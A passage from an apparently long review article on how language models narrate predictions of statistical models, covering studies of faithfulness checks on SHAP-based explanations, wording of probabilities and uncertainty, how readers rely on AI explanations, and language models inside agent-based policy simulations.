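Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got at least 96% of the signs right when they wrote from genuine tables. The team then reversed the order of the features and all of their signs, so that scoring many goals, for example, seemed to lower a football team's chance of providing the Man of the Match. Between 15% and 31% of the signs the models wrote, depending on the model, still matched the original table, compared with about 4% if they had copied the new table as accurately as the old one. In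 those cases the model had written the more plausible direction instead of the one in the table. In the data on students, this happened most often with the number of classes a student had failed, where a positive effect is hard to explain.

### Revising until the check passes

The same check can guide corrections. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (XAI stands for explainable AI), He and Martens (2026) had one language model write about the four most important features in each case. The same model then extracted the claims in a separate call, and a plain rule compared them with the SHAP table. If the rule found a mismatch, the model received a short message naming the feature and the type of error, and revised its narrative. The process stopped when the rule found no errors, or after two revisions.

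The test used 100 cases, 20 from each of five datasets on exam results, football awards, credit risk, diabetes and stroke. An older DeepSeek model had written the starting narratives. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both writer and checker, the number of unfaithful narratives fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two.

He and Martens also tried more elaborate designs. A critic told the writer how to correct each error, either in fixed phrases or through a language model that summarised them. A coherence editor, also a language model, suggested changes to make the text flow better. The table gives the number of narratives, out of 100, that the check still marked as unfaithful at the end:

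| Design | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Mistral Medium 3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker only | 3 | 6 | 14 | 21 | 23 |
| With language-model critic | 9 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| With fixed-phrase critic | 8 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| With language-model critic and editor | 28 | 25 | 21 | 47 | 28 |
| With fixed-phrase critic and editor | 25 | 24 | 24 | 41 | 35 |

The coherence editor did the most damage because it worked from the text without access to the SHAP table. In one credit case, it recommended grouping all the favourable factors, which broke the order of importance. It also sometimes recommended reversing a feature's direction to match common sense. The designs with an editor kept revising narratives that had already passed the check, which created more opportunities for errors, so some of the gap may come from the missing stopping rule.

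The critics could turn a correct error report into a wrong instruction. One narrative about a student listed the features in the right order but introduced the least important with "most critically". The checker correctly reported a rank error. The critic then told the writer to reorder the sentences, which were already in order, and to change nothing else, so the misleading phrase stayed. With the checker's vaguer message, Claude could change the wording. Weaker models, however, needed the critic's detail. DeepSeek-V3.2 left 14 errors in the simplest design, ten of them because the message identified an error without giving the correction.

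Claude's advantage in the simplest design is smaller than it appears in the table, because the checker also made mistakes. If a narrative calls one feature's effect "slight" and another's "minor", their order is a matter of opinion, and the checker often ranked them wrongly. When He and Martens read the flagged narratives and discounted such cases, Claude did about equally well in the three designs without an editor. Having five different models extract the claims and vote reduced Claude's remaining errors from three to one, but worsened the results for DeepSeek-V3.2 in several designs, because it was the best extractor and the other models outvoted it.

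The fall from 30 to 3 also depends on the starting narratives. He and Martens generated the starting set four times and kept the worst run to leave room for improvement. In further tests with the fixed-phrase critic, Claude reached almost the same accuracy whether it began with good narratives, bad ones or its own, so the final error rate is more informative than the 90% reduction. But that rate was measured with the same check that guided the revisions, and the same model did both the writing and the extracting. A narrative that misled the extractor would count as faithful, and the team did not look for such cases.

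GPT-5 ended with 97% of the ranks right when each narrative had to cover four features, but 83% when it had to cover eight.

### Falsehoods that fit the decision

Nobody had reversed the tables in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, but similar errors appeared. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five models explain 400 unfavourable decisions, such as a refused loan or a rejected law school application. Each model received the three features with the largest SHAP values. These are the shares of values, signs and ranks that the narratives got right:

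| Model | Value | Sign | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

A model from another company extracted the claims, and the researchers found its output fully correct for 94 of the 100 narratives they checked by hand.

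In 86% of the sign errors, the narrative presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the decision against them. The two small models did this with 51% to 59% of helpful features, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it with 3%. In data on Saudi employees, one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o-mini presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment.

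Sometimes all three features had helped the person, so the writer had no listed reason for the decision. Ministral 14B and Mistral Large then made up a reason, for instance by telling students who had never failed a class that their record showed past challenges. This is hallucination in the ordinary sense, and retrieving more documents would not prevent it, because the correct facts were already in the prompt.

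*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) reports a similar failure by an even smaller model in a credit-risk system. In the one case audited, a 2.7-billion-parameter model described three of the four main factors as raising the risk when they had lowered it. The prompt contained only the top-ranked factors and basic information, and the settings removed random variation. Pratama and Tseng conclude that developers need to check the text after the model writes it. One case from a very small model cannot show how common the problem is, but they also found a reason to expect it. In their credit model, income raised the predicted risk for some applicants and lowered it for others, in nearly equal numbers. A language model that relies on a general belief about income will therefore often be wrong about a particular applicant.

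### Unequal explanations

Errors can affect one group more than another even when they don't depend on group membership. In the Saudi data, 53% of the women and 26% of the men had one to five years of experience. As a result, GPT-4o-mini gave the right direction for the most important feature for 37% of women and 70% of men. Changing an employee's stated age group hardly affected the accuracy of their explanation, which suggests that the errors came from the other features.

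Van den Bulck and colleagues also found differences that rank, sign and value checks cannot detect. The prompts gave each person's race, sex, age or health, depending on the dataset, and stated that the prediction model had not used this information. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a disclaimer (for example, that race and gender had played no role) for 38% of non-white law school applicants and 12% of white ones. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white and changed nothing else, their rate fell to 10%.

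The disclaimer is true, but it takes up space in a narrative limited to 250 words. When the prompt disclosed race, non-white applicants' narratives mentioned 14.7% of the features outside the top three, compared with 28.0% when it did not, so those applicants got less information about their own case.

GPT-4o-mini mentioned students' health almost only when it was poor, and nearly half of these mentions included a claim that health had affected the result. GPT-4.1's tone was less positive for boys (0.37 on a scale from −1 to 1) than for girls (0.44), and its score for girls dropped to 0.36 when the prompt labelled them as boys.

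Withholding such attributes removed most of the differences in tone and content, but it did not correct the false signs, and it made GPT-4o-mini misstate some employees' job offers more often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant differences between groups without the attributes in the prompt, although with 100 people per dataset the study could have missed small ones.

### Adherence and synthesis

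Adding sources and rules to the prompt does not reliably stop a language model from using outside information. *NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that predicts whether intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. To explain the prediction, a language model received the main SHAP features, the patient's measurements, a hierarchy of medical terms, a set of clinical thresholds and the patient's notes. Ordinary code prepared the lists of features and values, and the prompt set rules for every section.

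The narratives still included information found in none of these sources. A small model, Gemma 3 4B, sometimes wrote that a patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two heart drugs, when the data showed otherwise. The team got better results from a 14-billion-parameter model but did not measure how often either model hallucinated.

A language-model judge scored the narratives higher than plain lists of SHAP values, at 0.81 out of 1 overall against 0.56. Faithfulness scores were nearly equal, at 0.76 for the narratives and 0.75 for the lists. The largest gain was in "sensemaking", where the lists scored 0.27 and the narratives 0.79. These scores suggest that the narratives organised the evidence better without representing it more accurately, but the judge was not a clinician.

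Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions*, got much closer to full faithfulness by leaving the language model less to work out. Their narratives describe how the importance of different features in a share-price model changed over six months. The language model had to attach an evidence identifier to each factual claim, and a program compared the claim with the stored evidence. The team then varied how much of the analysis ordinary code did in advance:

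| What Qwen3-32B received | Claims that matched the evidence | Correct trends | Correct comparisons between features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly importance figures | 69.6% | 34.0% | 52.5% |
| Also the size and direction of each change | 90.3% | 99.0% | 57.3% |
| Also which features had overtaken others | 99.6% | 93.1% | 100.0% |

The model made far fewer errors when it could copy a trend than when it had to infer one from six numbers. Having other software do the computation usually reduces errors, and here it did so in the explanation instead of the prediction. The percentages cover only the structured claims that accompany each narrative, so there could still be errors in the prose, which the program did not check.

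Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rate the prose of 400 narratives from the most heavily prepared version. The narratives averaged 4.93 out of 5 for keeping within the evidence but only 2.03 for combining it into an interpretation. The team suggests that the restrictions may limit the model's ability to connect the facts. That is plausible, but the judge did not rate narratives from the less prepared versions, which might have scored just as low on combining the evidence.

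He and Martens provide more direct evidence of a trade-off. Adding their coherence editor improved the flow of the text but increased the number of errors. Part of this trade-off is hard to avoid. A narrative that only restates the table is easy to check but adds little to it, while explaining why a feature matters, or how two features fit together, usually requires knowledge from outside the table. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues asked their models to suggest such reasons, but the rank, sign and value checks cannot judge them.

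Some extra context can be checked against evidence, and readers may find it useful. Kim and colleagues added past periods when the features' importance had changed similarly, along with what share prices did next. Ten non-expert readers, each judging two cases, rated these narratives 3.62 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.16 for narratives without the history. With the history included, claims still matched the evidence 98.9% of the time. The sample is small, and the ratings measure how useful readers found the text, not whether they made better decisions.

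### Faithful accounts of poor models

A narrative can pass every check and still mislead, because the checks compare it only with the SHAP table. In data on German loans from the 1970s, a "critical" credit history counted in the applicant's favour. GPT-4o-mini always described it as a disadvantage, which misdescribed the model. A faithful narrative would tell the applicant that the "critical" history had helped, and someone applying for a loan today could easily take that as advice.

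If a hospital's model predicts the wrong outcome, as in the earlier follow-up programme example, a faithful narrative would list heart failure as lowering the patient's risk. The narrative would describe the model accurately, but the hospital still should not use that model to choose patients.

SHAP is also only one way to attribute a model's predictions to its features. Pratama and Tseng compared it with LIME, which approximates a complex model near one case with a simple linear one. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features but agreed only weakly on the order, with a rank correlation of 0.43. A narrative could therefore pass a rank check against SHAP but fail one against LIME.

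A clear explanation also doesn't show how often the model is wrong. The most accurate predictor in the heart failure study would give a patient who died a higher risk than a survivor 77% of the time, but at the threshold the team used, it identified only 18% of the patients who died. A doctor reading a faithful explanation of a low-risk prediction would learn which measurements had lowered the score, but not that the model misses most deaths. The share-price model's predicted rankings had an average correlation of only 0.036 with the actual ones, where 1 would be perfect. Small correlations can still be useful to an investor who holds shares in many companies, but a fluent paragraph about one company could make the prediction seem much more certain than it is.

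*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good narratives help a reader recognise bad predictions. It used forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, some of which were wrong by as much as 80%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 stood in for human readers, so the results may not apply to people. These judges correctly estimated the size of the forecasting error 41.7% of the time when given the data, the SHAP values and the forecasting model's accuracy figures, and 39.2% of the time when also given a narrative. The difference was not statistically significant, and narratives did not improve accuracy on any of the other four tasks.

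In one of those tasks, the researchers altered the inputs so that they no longer resembled the forecasting model's training data. The narratives still gave reasons for the resulting forecasts, and the judges who read them flagged fewer of the forecasts as unreliable.

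## Putting a model's probability into words

A program can check a narrative's claims about features against a table of SHAP values, but checking how the narrative describes the prediction itself is harder. If a model gives a patient a 25% risk of cancer and the report calls cancer "unlikely", nothing in the model's output shows whether 25% counts as unlikely. The choice of word matters even when the estimate is accurate, because the patient may see only the word.

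### Likelihood and uncertainty

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested how well nine language models choose words to describe both how likely a predicted event is and how uncertain that estimate is.

Suppose a prediction model produces many estimates for each patient instead of a single probability. For two patients, the most likely value is 25%. For the first, 95% of the estimates lie between about 15% and 39%, and for the second, between about 22% and 28%. The same likelihood word, such as "unlikely", suits both, but the second estimate is much more precise, so it should get a more confident uncertainty word. A doctor might order another test for the first patient, whose risk could be close to 40%.

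The team simulated predictions like these with the beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The mode m sets the most likely value. A second number, k, works roughly like the number of past cases behind the estimate, so a higher k gives a narrower curve. The curve's two standard parameters are

α = m(k − 2) + 1 and β = (1 − m)(k − 2) + 1

The first patient has m = 0.25 and k = 50, which gives α = 13 and β = 37. The second has the same m but k = 950.

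Cerda-Mardini and colleagues combined ten values of m (0.05 to 0.95) with ten values of k (50 to 950). For each of the 100 combinations, they drew 100 estimates and put them into a prompt about one of six situations, such as a flood, a possible cancer or a restaurant recommendation. The language model had to pick one of seven likelihood terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven uncertainty terms, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The team ran every prompt ten times at each of ten settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

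### Scoring the choice of words

The calibration score measures whether a model's words follow the order of the underlying numbers. Across all pairs of predictions that the model described with different words, it counts how often the stronger word went with the higher number. The number is m for likelihood and k for uncertainty. The score then falls if the model left any of the seven words unused.

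For example, suppose a model calls events with probabilities of 15% and 35% "unlikely", and events with probabilities of 25% and 75% "likely". Four pairs of events have different words. Three are in the right order, but the 35% event got a weaker word than the 25% event, so the model scores 0.75 before the penalty. The penalty for using only two of the seven words multiplies this by log 2 / log 7, or about 0.36, which leaves 0.27.

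The consistency score is the share of repeated answers that matched when the prompt was identical. Both scores run from 0 to 1:

| Model | Likelihood calibration | Uncertainty calibration | Likelihood consistency | Uncertainty consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
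| Mistral-7B | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.49 |

GPT-5.4 was nearly perfect at describing likelihood, but no model scored above 0.40 on uncertainty. Consistency was a poor guide to calibration, as in the tax cases where models repeated the same mistake. DeepSeek-R1-7B almost always used the same likelihood word when given the same prompt, but it had the lowest likelihood calibration of any model.

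The calibration score only checks order, so a model could call a 30% risk "likely" and a 60% risk "very likely" without lowering its score. The team therefore also compared the likelihood words with published ranges, including those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. GPT-5.4's words were off by an average of 8 percentage points. Most of the other models were off by 24 to 41 points and tended to overstate the likelihood. Calling a 25% risk "about as likely as not" is an error of about 25 points, and in a medical report it would be a hallucination even if the prediction behind it were sound.

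### Supplying the exact statistics

A language model could choose the wrong word because it misjudged the 100 estimates or because it cannot match words to numbers. To separate these explanations, the team repeated the experiment with the exact values of m and k in the prompt. Calibration did not improve for any model on either task. GPT-5.4's results stayed the same, and several smaller models did slightly worse. However, the situation described in the prompt had less influence on the choice of words.

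In this version, the quantity, the inputs and the computed values were all correct, so the remaining errors must have come from narration. A better statistical model would not correct these errors, which is a problem for hybrid designs that leave the wording to the language model. The evidence is stronger for likelihood than for certainty, since most people understand a probability of 0.25, but few would know whether a "hypothetical prior sample size" (k) of 350 makes an estimate "highly certain" or only "somewhat certain". It is therefore less surprising that adding k to the prompt did not help.

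### How bad are the uncertainty scores?

The uncertainty scores are low partly because k was chosen as the standard. For a given k, estimates vary less when the most likely value is close to 0 or 1. The standard deviation is about 3.5 percentage points when the most likely value is 5% and k = 50, and about 4.0 points when the most likely value is 45% and k = 150. The score requires a more confident word for the second prediction because its k is higher, even though its estimates vary more.

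When the team scored the same answers by variance, which is closer to the paper's own definition of uncertainty, GPT-5.4 rose from 0.37 to 0.57. Qwen3-32B reached 0.54, GPT-4.1-mini 0.46 and Olmo3-7B 0.42. The other five models stayed at or below 0.40.

The penalty for unused words also has a large effect. A model that chose among all seven words at random would score about 0.5, while one that always gave the same word would score zero. Scores below 0.40 therefore mainly reflect that the models used few words, usually "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain". A model that used three words could score at most 0.56, even if it ranked the spreads perfectly. GPT-5.4 could have scored 0.57 by using about three words and ranking the spreads almost perfectly, or by using more words and ranking the spreads less accurately.

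Using few words may have been reasonable here. The standard deviations in the experiment ranged from about 0.7 to 7 percentage points, whereas estimates spread evenly from 0% to 100% would have a standard deviation of 29 points, so none of the predictions was vague enough to be called "completely uncertain". Cerda-Mardini and colleagues suggest that some models may also have avoided extreme words out of appropriate caution. Such caution might be expected to produce lower scores for floods and cancer than for restaurants, but they found no consistent effect of the stakes.

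Shortening the list to five words for each property did not solve the problem. GPT-5.4's likelihood score fell to 0.79, and no model scored above 0.24 on uncertainty. The fixed lists made scoring possible, but a model writing freely could give a range or explain why the estimate is imprecise. Six of the nine models were also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-5.4 was the only large commercial model, and the test included no GPT-6 models.

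### Printing the number beside the word

Software can copy the probability and its range from the prediction model into the report. The first patient's report could say that cancer is "unlikely (25%, with a plausible range of 15% to 39%)". The number and range would match the prediction model's output whatever word the language model chose. Ordinary code could also choose the word, by assigning one to each range of probabilities, and would never describe a higher probability with a word that means less likely.

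A number also helps because people disagree about what probability words mean. In one of the earlier studies compiled in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), the middle half of answers for "likely" ranged from 55% to 85%. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), people agree fairly well on only a few expressions, such as "very likely" and "unlikely".

The same problem affects climate reports. A presentation published by the IPCC (2016) describes experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, in which members of the public took the panel's probability words to mean values much closer to 50% than the panel intended. Readers who saw the numerical range in the sentence itself, for example "very likely (greater than 90%)", understood the statements better than readers who had a separate table translating the words into numbers.

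Printing the number therefore fixes the wording error and reduces misunderstanding. But a reader who sees "likely" next to 25% still has to decide which to believe, and may not use the number well.

### Do readers check?

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026; announced by Analysis Group, 2026) reviews 18 earlier studies to examine how people respond to AI advisors that hallucinate. It contains no new experiment. It separates three things that researchers often combine: whether people suspect an answer may be wrong, whether they check it, and whether they act on it. Nearly all the studies measured how people acted, and few measured suspicion directly. None compared different kinds of content, so they can't show whether readers are more careful with numbers than with other claims.

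General warnings had the weakest effects. In one randomised trial, warning medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail were more promising and helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. For the heart failure model described earlier, such a description could be that it misses most of the patients who die.

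A good model also does not guarantee a good decision. Blanchard and colleagues cite a trial in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. The language models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their ordinary resources.

In a survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of respondents said that high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) recorded what people did. They gave 192 participants eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o-mini. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants could click links or search the web before deciding.

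Participants who saw no information about uncertainty clicked a link for about 56% of questions and searched the web for 34%. A single uncertainty score for the whole answer did not significantly change either rate, or how often participants agreed with the model. But when the display split the answer into reasoning steps with a score for each, link clicks fell to 32% and searches to 25%. The more detailed display may have made people think the answer had already been checked. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, and the differences were not significant.

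The language model in this experiment estimated its own uncertainty, and such estimates are often overconfident, so the experiment does not show that readers ignore good probabilities. A tested statistical model could supply better numbers. The checking rates may also be higher than in everyday use, because the links and search panel were right next to the answer.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) used six obscure film questions, chosen because a language model was likely to invent the answers. Access to the model made participants less likely to say they didn't know, even though its advice was often wrong.

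### Do explanations improve reliance?

People rely on advice appropriately when they follow it if it is right and reject it if it is wrong. Researchers often measure both by asking people to answer before and after they see the advice. An explanation should help people correct their own mistakes without making them give up correct answers.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) is the closest test of the hybrid design from the previous section. The 306 participants judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy, then saw a prediction model's advice, which was right 70% of the time. One group received no explanation. Another could use a dashboard with SHAP values and four other kinds of explanation. Three more groups received the same kinds of explanation through a chat: one with fixed replies, one that also referred to the features participants had considered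 important, and one in which GPT-4 selected and described the explanations.

| What participants saw | Adopted correct advice after a wrong answer | Kept a correct answer despite wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Chat with fixed replies | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Chat adapted to the participant | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| Chat with GPT-4 | 48% | 11% | 63% |

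Every kind of explanation made people much more likely to abandon a correct answer. GPT-4's version had the largest effect, significantly larger than the dashboard's, and the participants who used GPT-4's version also understood the least about which features mattered to the prediction. Only the chat with fixed replies significantly increased how often people took correct advice, and the differences in accuracy were not significant.

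The explanations came from real calculations on the prediction model, so GPT-4 did not have to invent reasons for participants to rely too much on the advice. However, the researchers did not report how faithful GPT-4's descriptions were, and errors in them could have caused some of the extra harm. Still, a participant who followed every piece of advice would have been right 70% of the time, more often than the average participant in any group.

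*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of the same pattern. Its 320 participants predicted people's incomes or students' exam results, with advice from GPT-4o. They followed the advice more often when it came with a neutral written explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. Reliance rose at least as much for wrong predictions as for right ones, and accuracy did not change. GPT-4o made the predictions itself, so the experiment tests explanations in general, not explanations of a separate statistical model.

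Explanations may also raise confidence regardless of what they contain. Lukassen and colleagues gave their language-model judges placebo text, and the results indicated that the mere presence of text raised the judges' confidence.

### When readers can check the evidence

Sources have sometimes been better than explanations at helping people decide which answers to rely on. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers and increased their reliance on right ones. But a source can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

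In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer questions alone, then again after seeing a language model's answer with passages from medical literature. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

The doctors also judged whether each passage supported the model's answer. When the model was wrong and the doctor had initially been right, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no passage seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and doctors already inclined to accept the model's answer may have judged the passages more generously, so the experiment does not prove that the passages caused doctors to change their answers.

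Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that explanations clearly helped on one task. They gave 80 people logic questions from the US law school admission test, along with AI answers that were right 60% of the time. Participants who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% of the questions right, while those who also read a language model's explanation got 72.5% right. The explanations also raised the share of AI errors that participants corrected, from 27.5% to 47.5%.

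The same team found no such benefit on visual puzzles. In an experiment with 27 people, participants' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) after they saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

The logic questions contain everything a reader needs to test the argument, but someone judging a loan applicant cannot tell from a list of SHAP values whether the applicant will repay. This may be why explanations helped in one case and caused overreliance in the other, although the experiments also used different models and types of explanation. Cohen's comparisons had only 20 people per group, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

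Cohen and colleagues also showed some participants the AI's probability for each possible answer. Their accuracy on the logic questions was 47.0%, about the same as with the AI's answer alone. On the visual puzzles, it was 60.5%, the highest of any group, but not significantly higher than in the other groups with AI help.

Cohen and colleagues then applied a simple rule to the answers they had already collected from this puzzle group. The rule accepted the AI's answer if its highest probability was far enough above the second highest, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%, which suggests that participants had not fully used the information in the probabilities. The rule still needs to be tested with new participants.

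## Policy simulation: language models inside rule-based models

Governments often have to choose a policy before anyone can observe its effects, so researchers test policies on simulated populations. In an agent-based model, many simulated people or firms follow explicit rules, and researchers observe the combined effect. Modellers call these people or firms agents, although most are a few lines of code and involve no language model.

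The best-known example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which red and blue households live on a grid. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a household stays if at least 70% of its neighbours belong to its own group, and otherwise moves to a random empty cell. A red household with five red neighbours out of six (83%) stays, but one with four out of six (67%) moves. As households repeat this rule, red and blue clusters can form, although no rule requires them. The model became famous because even a modest preference for similar neighbours can have this effect.

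A language model can be combined with a rule-based simulation in two ways. It can make some of the decisions inside the simulation, such as whether a farmer waters a field during a drought, so its judgments affect the result. Or it can run the simulation at a user's request and explain the output, in which case the simulation does all of the computation.

### Simulated farmers and a water limit

*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) argues for the first hybrid. It reviews 74 recent studies and contains no new experiment. When a simulation consists only of language models talking to each other, nothing outside the text determines who owns what. In one test world the review cites, agents followed the rules of conversation but made false claims about their resources. A rule-based simulation can keep accounts and reject a purchase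 that the buyer cannot afford. It can also store each person's debts and commitments, so they do not depend on what the language model retrieves from a long history. The language model can judge social situations for which modellers have no formula.

The review's main example is a hypothetical simulation of farmers during a drought. A language model gives each farmer three scores between 0 and 1, one for the farmer's attitude to watering (given the likely crop loss and fines), one for what the neighbours are doing, and one for how much control the farmer feels over the situation. The simulation combines the scores using fixed weights and multiplies the result by the amount of water the crop needs.

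With invented numbers, let the scores be 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6, the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the crop's needs 500 cubic metres. The farmer then asks for

(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) × 500 = 320 cubic metres

If the farmer's remaining allowance is 250, the simulation permits 250 and subtracts that amount from the local water supply.

Suppose the language model misjudged this farmer, whose attitude score should have been 0.2. The correct request would have been 170 cubic metres. The simulation would accept either 170 or 250, because both are within the allowance. Its checks rule out impossible withdrawals but do not show which possible withdrawal a real farmer would choose. They can also rule out realistic behaviour. The example enforces legal limits as strictly as the physical limit of an empty pond, so a regulator could not use it to study illegal pumping.

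Taillandier and colleagues warn of "physics washing", in which a precise model of rivers or roads makes an untested model of human behaviour seem equally trustworthy. They propose replacing the language model with a simple rule fitted to the same data about people. If the overall results stay the same, the language model adds nothing to the explanation. Their review does not report running this test. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) similarly argues that developers should publish how they validated a simulation and who should interpret it.

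Some experimental evidence supports the warning. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026), language models played a repeated game that people had played in an earlier study. In each round, players either cooperated with their neighbours or tried to profit at their expense. Both choices were always allowed, so a rule check would not have flagged either one. From nine models, the team selected the one whose average cooperation was closest to the human data. On a regular grid, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average and the model's players in 29%. Individual rates varied less among the simulated players, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points compared with 17 among people. On a second network, the spread was much closer to that of people, but the simulated players still responded differently to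 what their neighbours had done.

### One language model among 320 households

Blando and colleagues tested the effect of having a language model make part of one household's decision in the segregation model. Their grid had 400 cells, about 320 of them occupied. The language model read one sentence about each neighbour, either "Sky is beautiful" for blue or "Fire is beautiful" for red. It then had to call one tool for each similar neighbour and a different tool for each dissimilar one. The segregation model's ordinary rule used the resulting count to decide whether the household moved.

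The team first tried four sizes of the Qwen3.5 model on short versions of this task. The two smallest, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, sometimes chose the wrong tool or never finished. The 4 and 9 billion parameter versions made no mistakes, but the hardest test had only three neighbours, while a household on the grid can have eight. The simulation would not have caught a miscount. If the language model overlooked one of the five red neighbours in the earlier example, the household would make a permitted move when it should have stayed.

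In the full simulation, the share of satisfied households rose from about 65% to nearly 100% over 60 steps, with or without the language model. Twenty runs took about 2 seconds with the ordinary rule and 8,917 seconds with the language model.

The paper concludes that the language model did not change the simulation's dynamics, but the test was too coarse to detect a small change. One household is about 0.3% of the population, and the confidence intervals could be as wide as 10 percentage points, so a household that always miscounted might well have gone unnoticed. The correct count was also the one the original rule would give, so the experiment measures reliability and cost, not whether a language model makes simulated people more realistic.

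### Assumptions drafted before the simulation

A language model can also be used before the simulation starts, which avoids the long running time. Faiud, Khaleghy and colleagues (2026) tried this in *LLM-Assisted Behavioural and Scenario Augmentation for Agent-Based Energy Adoption Models*, using a calibrated model of Irish dairy farms. The farm model computes each farm's probability of installing solar panels from the expected profit. ChatGPT-5.5 drafted a conservative, a balanced and an optimistic set of adjustments to this probability. The researchers inspected and refined them by hand, then kept them fixed in every run. They also defined scenarios, such as an energy crisis, and used rules to check that each scenario's values were within permitted ranges.

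Each set of adjustments assigns weights to five factors, which the simulation scores from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. Take a farm that scores 80 for payback time, 70 for the grant, 50 for the price of exported electricity, 40 for loan terms and 60 for electricity costs. The balanced set's weights give a combined score of

50 + 0.30 × 30 + 0.20 × 20 + 0.20 × 0 − 0.15 × 10 + 0.15 × 10 = 63

The set's sensitivity of 0.5 turns this score into a multiplier:

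1 + 0.5 × (63 − 50) / 50 = 1.13

If the farm's original probability of installing panels was 10%, it is now 11.3%. These are the results for the most generous of three policies, which includes a 60% grant:

| Adjustment | Farms with panels by 2040 | Increase | Public cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,479 | – | €24.8 million |
| Conservative | 3,645 | 4.8% | €26.2 million |
| Balanced | 3,704 | 6.5% | €26.7 million |
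| Optimistic | 3,924 | 12.8% | €28.6 million |

The three sets stayed in the same order across policies, scenarios and random seeds. Faiud and colleagues conclude that suggestions from a language model can enter a calibrated model without making it unstable. The experiment supports this, but much of the stability comes from the formula. The prompt specified modest, moderate and stronger adjustments, and the results came out in that order. The upper limits on the multipliers, meant to prevent unrealistic growth, never take effect. For example, the balanced multiplier cannot exceed 1.5 even without its limit of 1.6.

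The study does not show that farmers behave this way. The original profit calculation already includes grants, export prices, loan terms and electricity costs, so the adjustments count the same influences twice. Farmers may respond to a grant more strongly than its effect on profit would suggest, but testing that would require data on their decisions. The study acknowledges that its adjustments are not measurements of farmers' behaviour and were not compared with adjustments written by experts.

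### An assistant that runs the simulation

In *Simulation Agent* (2025), Kleiman, Frank and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC propose the second kind of hybrid. Their system is mainly for business users who cannot operate a simulation themselves. The user asks a question in ordinary language. GPT-4o then changes the input files, runs the simulation, retrieves a summary of the output and explains it.

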